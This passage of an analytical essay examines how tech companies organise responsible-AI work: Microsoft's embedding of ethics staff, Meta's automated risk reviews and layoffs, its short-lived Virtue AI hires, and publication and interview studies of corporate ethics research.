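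But a company can sincerely prefer embedding and also want speed, and Montgomery expressed both in the same meeting. Companies move AI engineers into product groups largely to get new technology to customers sooner. Ethics staff sometimes have to ask for a delay, so an arrangement that works well for engineers may not work for them. However, not every transfer was embedding, since most of RESIN went to another central department.

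### The argument over embedding

Crampton made the best case for embedding when she defended Microsoft's decision. She argued that no single team or discipline could make a whole company's AI responsible, and that Microsoft was following the approach it already used for privacy, security and accessibility. Each core business group had a senior leader for responsible AI, and Microsoft trained a large network of "champions" to help their colleagues. A specialist inside a product group can see a design without waiting for an invitation, while it is still easy to change. At Google, Lemoine had complained that the researchers had to persuade each product team to listen. Kashyap Kompella, an analyst whom TechTarget interviewed, saw some logic in bringing ethicists and engineers together because each group would better understand the other's goals and constraints.

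The main objection is that embedded staff answer to the people whose products they question. If a product manager's success depends on an early launch, an ethicist who reports to that manager takes a personal risk by asking for a delay. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond (2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*) that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is "not what they are primarily evaluated on". Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger was talking about product staff who assess their own work, but an ethicist with the same manager would face some of the same pressure.

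Crampton's comparison with privacy also has a weakness. A 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Meta to carry out privacy reviews, so its privacy staff had a regulator's support. An ethicist who objects to a lawful product usually has no such support. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had spread ethical principles through its organisation, but that this was "probably not long-term stable" without an extra team at the centre. Cansu Canca, an AI ethicist at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that relying on an office that sets rules reduced ethics to compliance, even though someone still had to work out what the principles meant in each case.

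A central team doesn't always have influence either. Microsoft's ethics and society team was central, but its members said the company ignored its main proposals for Bing Image Creator, and Google launched Bard against the advice of RESIN's reviewers. Kompella advises companies both to involve ethics staff during development and to keep a separate layer of governance for risk, legal and compliance oversight. This position seems the most convincing, provided the separate layer can stop a launch.

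### Microsoft and Meta in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft now has something close to Kompella's hybrid. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes champions inside the product groups and central reviews before release. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. It also handled more than 450 "sensitive uses", such as systems that could cause serious injury, restrict human rights or affect someone's access to healthcare. That was almost a quarter of all such cases it had received since 2019. Its red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025. Microsoft also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which could help embedded staff who disagree with their managers.

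These are Microsoft's own figures, and the number of reviews does not measure how often a review changed or stopped a product. Kevin Scott, one of the two executives Montgomery named as the source of the pressure for speed, co-leads the council that oversees responsible AI. His role gives the council authority, but it also means that one of the people judging the risks has a strong interest in fast releases.

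Meta has relied more on automation. Internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained in May 2025 described a plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a product update before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of requirements that the team itself must confirm it has met. People review a project only in some cases, such as when it involves a new kind of risk or the team asks for a review.

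Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents showed it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy employee, thought AI could reduce duplicated work if humans kept a check on it. Krieger also saw room for streamlining, but warned that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

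Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that Meta laid off more than 100 people who worked on privacy and risk in October 2025, and that a company memo gave automation as the reason. Meta also cut 600 jobs from its AI division, Superintelligence Labs, that week, according to Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. The risk staff did the kind of independent checking that critics of embedding wanted to preserve, though they were not the old Responsible AI team.

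In June 2026 Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, a security start-up, to stress-test and improve its AI safety measures (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*). Zuckerberg also said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for additional safety checks and was working with external evaluators, according to Kanchwala in *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*. If Meta did delay Muse for this reason, it was still willing to give up some speed for safety.

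The Virtue AI arrangement lasted about three months. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson saying that it "didn't work out as planned". The Korean news report *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026) adds that the spokesperson blamed a clash of working styles and said Superintelligence Labs was still working on safety, alignment and risk management. Such a clash is weak evidence about Meta's priorities, but the company lost the specialists it had hired to test its safeguards.

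## What publication counts and interview studies show

A company that breaks up its ethics team can still produce ethics research, because the researchers may keep publishing in their new roles. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) analysed papers from 2010 to 2022 to measure how much companies published. Their January 2026 revision did not extend the data.

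### Google's papers up to 2022

The researchers began with 1,771 companies that held at least one US patent in AI. They collected almost 680,000 peer-reviewed papers by those companies' staff, and more than five million from 100 leading universities for comparison. They trained a classifier on 7,355 examples to identify papers on responsible AI, using three specialist conferences (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) as a guide to what such research looks like. One part of the classifier scored a paper's abstract and contributed 70% of the final score. Another scored the title and the name of the journal or conference.

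The researchers checked 500 of the classifier's results by hand and found that 92.4% were right. Responsible AI papers are rare, however, so a classifier can have high overall accuracy by getting the more common kinds right. A keyword search and a separate language model produced the same general pattern, which is a better reason to trust the results.

Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, 34.5% had at least one responsible AI paper. Google, IBM and Microsoft stood out for publishing responsible AI research at rates comparable to those of elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three conferences between 2018 and 2022 had at least one author from industry, including ten with Google authors and nine with Microsoft authors.

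Companies contributed to roughly 20% to 23% of the papers at these conferences each year from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes Gebru's departure and nearly two years of Croak's group. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar trend at FAccT in 2023. If the dispute at Google had driven companies out of the field, that share should have fallen. Instead it stayed roughly level, while the companies' share of papers at conventional AI conferences rose from 29% to 37%.

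These figures are much less informative about Croak. The publication rate for Google covers 13 years, and she ran the group for only the last two. Older papers have had more time to gather citations, so a list of the most-cited ones favours the years when Gebru and Mitchell still worked at Google. The data also end before the breakups and transfers of 2023 and 2024. Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of Google's papers at the three conferences since 2022, which would be the obvious next test.

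Even that count would miss part of the problem staff described when they complained about publication approval, because a paper that a company blocks never enters the data. El Mhamdi's paper on the risks of large models came out without Google's name on it, so it would probably count as university research.

### Whether the research reached products

Patents cite the papers an invention builds on, so Ahmed and colleagues used patent citations to trace research into products. They found that US patents had cited 88 responsible AI papers with company authors, compared with 7,532 conventional AI papers. For university papers, the numbers were 396 and 15,236. IBM, Microsoft and Google held the most patents that cited responsible AI work. One IBM patent, for example, covers a way to detect unintended bias in chatbots and cites a paper on the ethics of dialogue systems.

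The raw numbers exaggerate the neglect because companies wrote far fewer responsible AI papers than conventional ones. The researchers use 2.5 responsible AI papers for every 100 conventional ones as a reference line. At that ratio, if patents cited both kinds at the same rate, they would cite about 190 responsible AI papers, not thousands. The actual figure, 88, is still low, but much of the gap with conventional papers could come from how few responsible AI papers companies published.

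Patents are also a poor record of ethics work. When Google blocked images of people in Imagen, it changed a product without inventing anything it could patent. A decision not to launch a product leaves no patent either, and research can take years to lead to one. The low count is therefore some evidence that responsible AI papers rarely contributed to new technology, but only weak evidence that ethics researchers had no influence on products.

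If the papers did not feed into products, companies may have had other reasons to publish them. Ahmed, Polidoro and Das take up this question in a 2026 working paper on responsible AI and the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. Ahmed and colleagues cite it for the suggestion that such papers may help a company with regulators or its reputation. The suggestion is plausible, but it also rests on patent citations, which can't show why a company approved a paper. A company could also publish for its reputation while its researchers were trying to fix a problem.

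### From bias to alignment and testing

The number of papers could also stay steady while their subjects changed. Ahmed and colleagues compared 391 responsible AI papers written only by company staff with 10,408 written only by university researchers. The company papers concentrated on technical subjects, such as explaining a model's predictions or making an algorithm fairer. University researchers wrote more about human rights, accountability and the effects on society. The comparison leaves out papers the two groups wrote together, which may well have been broader.

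*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has more recent data. The team gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and sorted the 1,178 that dealt with safety and reliability into eight categories. Company research increasingly concentrated on testing and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), while attention to bias declined. Strauss and colleagues make the stronger claim that only academic researchers now study ethics and bias.

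That last claim is probably too strong. An OpenAI model sorted the papers by title and abstract and could assign each to only one category, so a test for racial bias in a chatbot might have been classified as testing. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that several papers on flattery and persuasion ended up under alignment. Their search terms were also aimed at language models and other generative systems, so they would probably miss work like the study of heart-rhythm detection on darker skin that Croak described in 2021.

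The general shift is still believable, because it is large and fits what the companies were building. It is less clear how far Google's own researchers changed subject, because the company total includes Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best-known research is on alignment. Strauss and colleagues describe a similar emphasis at Google, along with work on privacy and security, but they count Google and DeepMind as one institution, so their findings can't be used to isolate Croak's group.

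A shift toward testing models before release could give researchers more influence on products, but it would not replace research on what happens to users afterwards. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

In the same data, Google's published research on generative AI of every kind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues suggest that Google may be holding research back for competitive reasons, and that DeepMind has changed from a research lab into the group that develops the Gemini product. A fall in Google's responsible AI papers over the same period might therefore be part of a wider decline in publishing rather than a judgement on ethics research.

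### What ethics staff told researchers

A publication count can't show what happens when an ethics researcher takes a problem to a product team. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours at talks and other events in 2022. They had approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The researchers changed the names of people and companies, so readers can't tell which accounts, if any, came from Google. One of the four authors worked at Google Research.

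Most of the ethics staff said product teams were friendly and willing to help. Trouble began when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Company leaders set deadlines, and product managers controlled time and money, including funds to replace a faulty dataset. A former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way". Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when major changes were expensive. Some ethics staff responded by avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offering to help make a better product.

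Companies rewarded teams for revenue or user numbers, which made ethics work more difficult. Some product teams also feared that a fairness measure would make their models less accurate. One interviewee said this fear was common but that he had not seen it come true. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that ignoring a harm would cost more money than preventing it. He never saw anyone find such proof, and without it the company carried on as before. Engineers who tried fairness tools wanted to know what score they had to reach, but there was no agreed answer. Gennai's fairness scores for Google's products have the same problem.

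The findings on reorganisations are the most relevant to Google. Ethics staff with little formal authority depended on knowing whom to persuade, and frequent restructuring broke up those relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. By this reasoning, each of Google's moves did some harm even if the new structure was better. Croak's long tenure may have reduced that harm by giving her researchers a stable leader, but the product teams around them kept changing.

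Ethics staff also took personal risks. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the one who had to blow the whistle, without protection. Interviewees thought the pressure was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Gebru. This suggests that her departure affected how ethics staff at other companies saw their own position, an effect that counts of Google's employees or papers would not measure.

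A small minority of interviewees described more formal arrangements, with mandatory impact assessments at the start of a project and a committee to review sensitive cases, and they generally approved of them. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to generalise from, but their answers fit Lemoine's complaint that researchers at Google had to win over product teams one by one.

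The interviews probably lean towards frustration, because Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in organisational barriers. But worse cases may be missing, since non-disclosure agreements kept many people from taking part. The study came out in June 2023, so most of the experiences in it probably predate the rush to match ChatGPT. Launch pressure already existed before companies competed over generative AI, though that competition may have made it worse.

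### More routine work with low priority

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems in industry. In the earlier studies, responsible AI usually depended on individual enthusiasts. Developers found bias by accident or discussed fairness in informal conversations. Studies published from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs, established procedures for fairness testing and more regular documentation. In some companies, managers had begun to judge employees' performance partly by how well they documented their work.

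Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies gave ethics work a lower priority than other AI development. They describe understaffed teams, short deadlines and insecure jobs, and many link understaffing to burnout. Leaders often resisted ethics work that would cost money or delay a launch. The most recent studies report some improvement as companies created dedicated roles, but the imbalance in staffing remained.

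Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Microsoft has an interest in the idea that responsible AI has matured, since it defended closing its ethics and society team by pointing to its wider programme. However, the finding on low priority is unflattering to companies like Microsoft and shows no obvious sign of having been softened. A more practical weakness is that counting studies does not measure how serious a problem is. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, which may therefore over-represent frustration too.

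The work could become more routine even as companies cut dedicated teams, perhaps because specialists create tools and procedures that other employees can then use. Once a company has a standard checklist, a product manager can fill it in without a central team, and the company may conclude that it needs fewer specialists. Embedding encourages this. Microsoft followed roughly this course after it closed its ethics and society team.

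A company risks keeping a procedure after losing the knowledge needed to use it well. In one study that Deng and colleagues describe, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. In another, participants tried to remove bias just by deleting sex from the data, which can leave the bias in place.

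The trend also combines very different organisations. A bank or hospital supplier may have hired its first responsible AI specialist in the same year that Meta broke up a team of 25. Studies published in 2023 often describe interviews from at least a year earlier, so the shift that Deng and colleagues date to 2023 may have begun before many of the cuts.

### Separating Croak's effect from other changes

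None of these studies isolates the effect of putting Google's ethics researchers under Croak. The publication data do not separate her group from the rest of Google, and the interview studies mostly combine accounts from several companies. Google also lost Gebru and Mitchell, revised its research review and promised to hire more staff at around the same time as the reorganization, so even a sharp change in the number of papers in 2021 could not be traced to any one of these events.

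A convincing test would follow the same researchers through the change and compare them with similar researchers at a company that did not reorganise. The closest example in Deng and colleagues' review is a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people had come to treat AI ethics as a more important issue. Because she interviewed the same people both times, a change in who agreed to talk cannot explain the difference. But the review does not connect these practitioners to Google, and Croak's appointment and the release of ChatGPT both came between the interviews.
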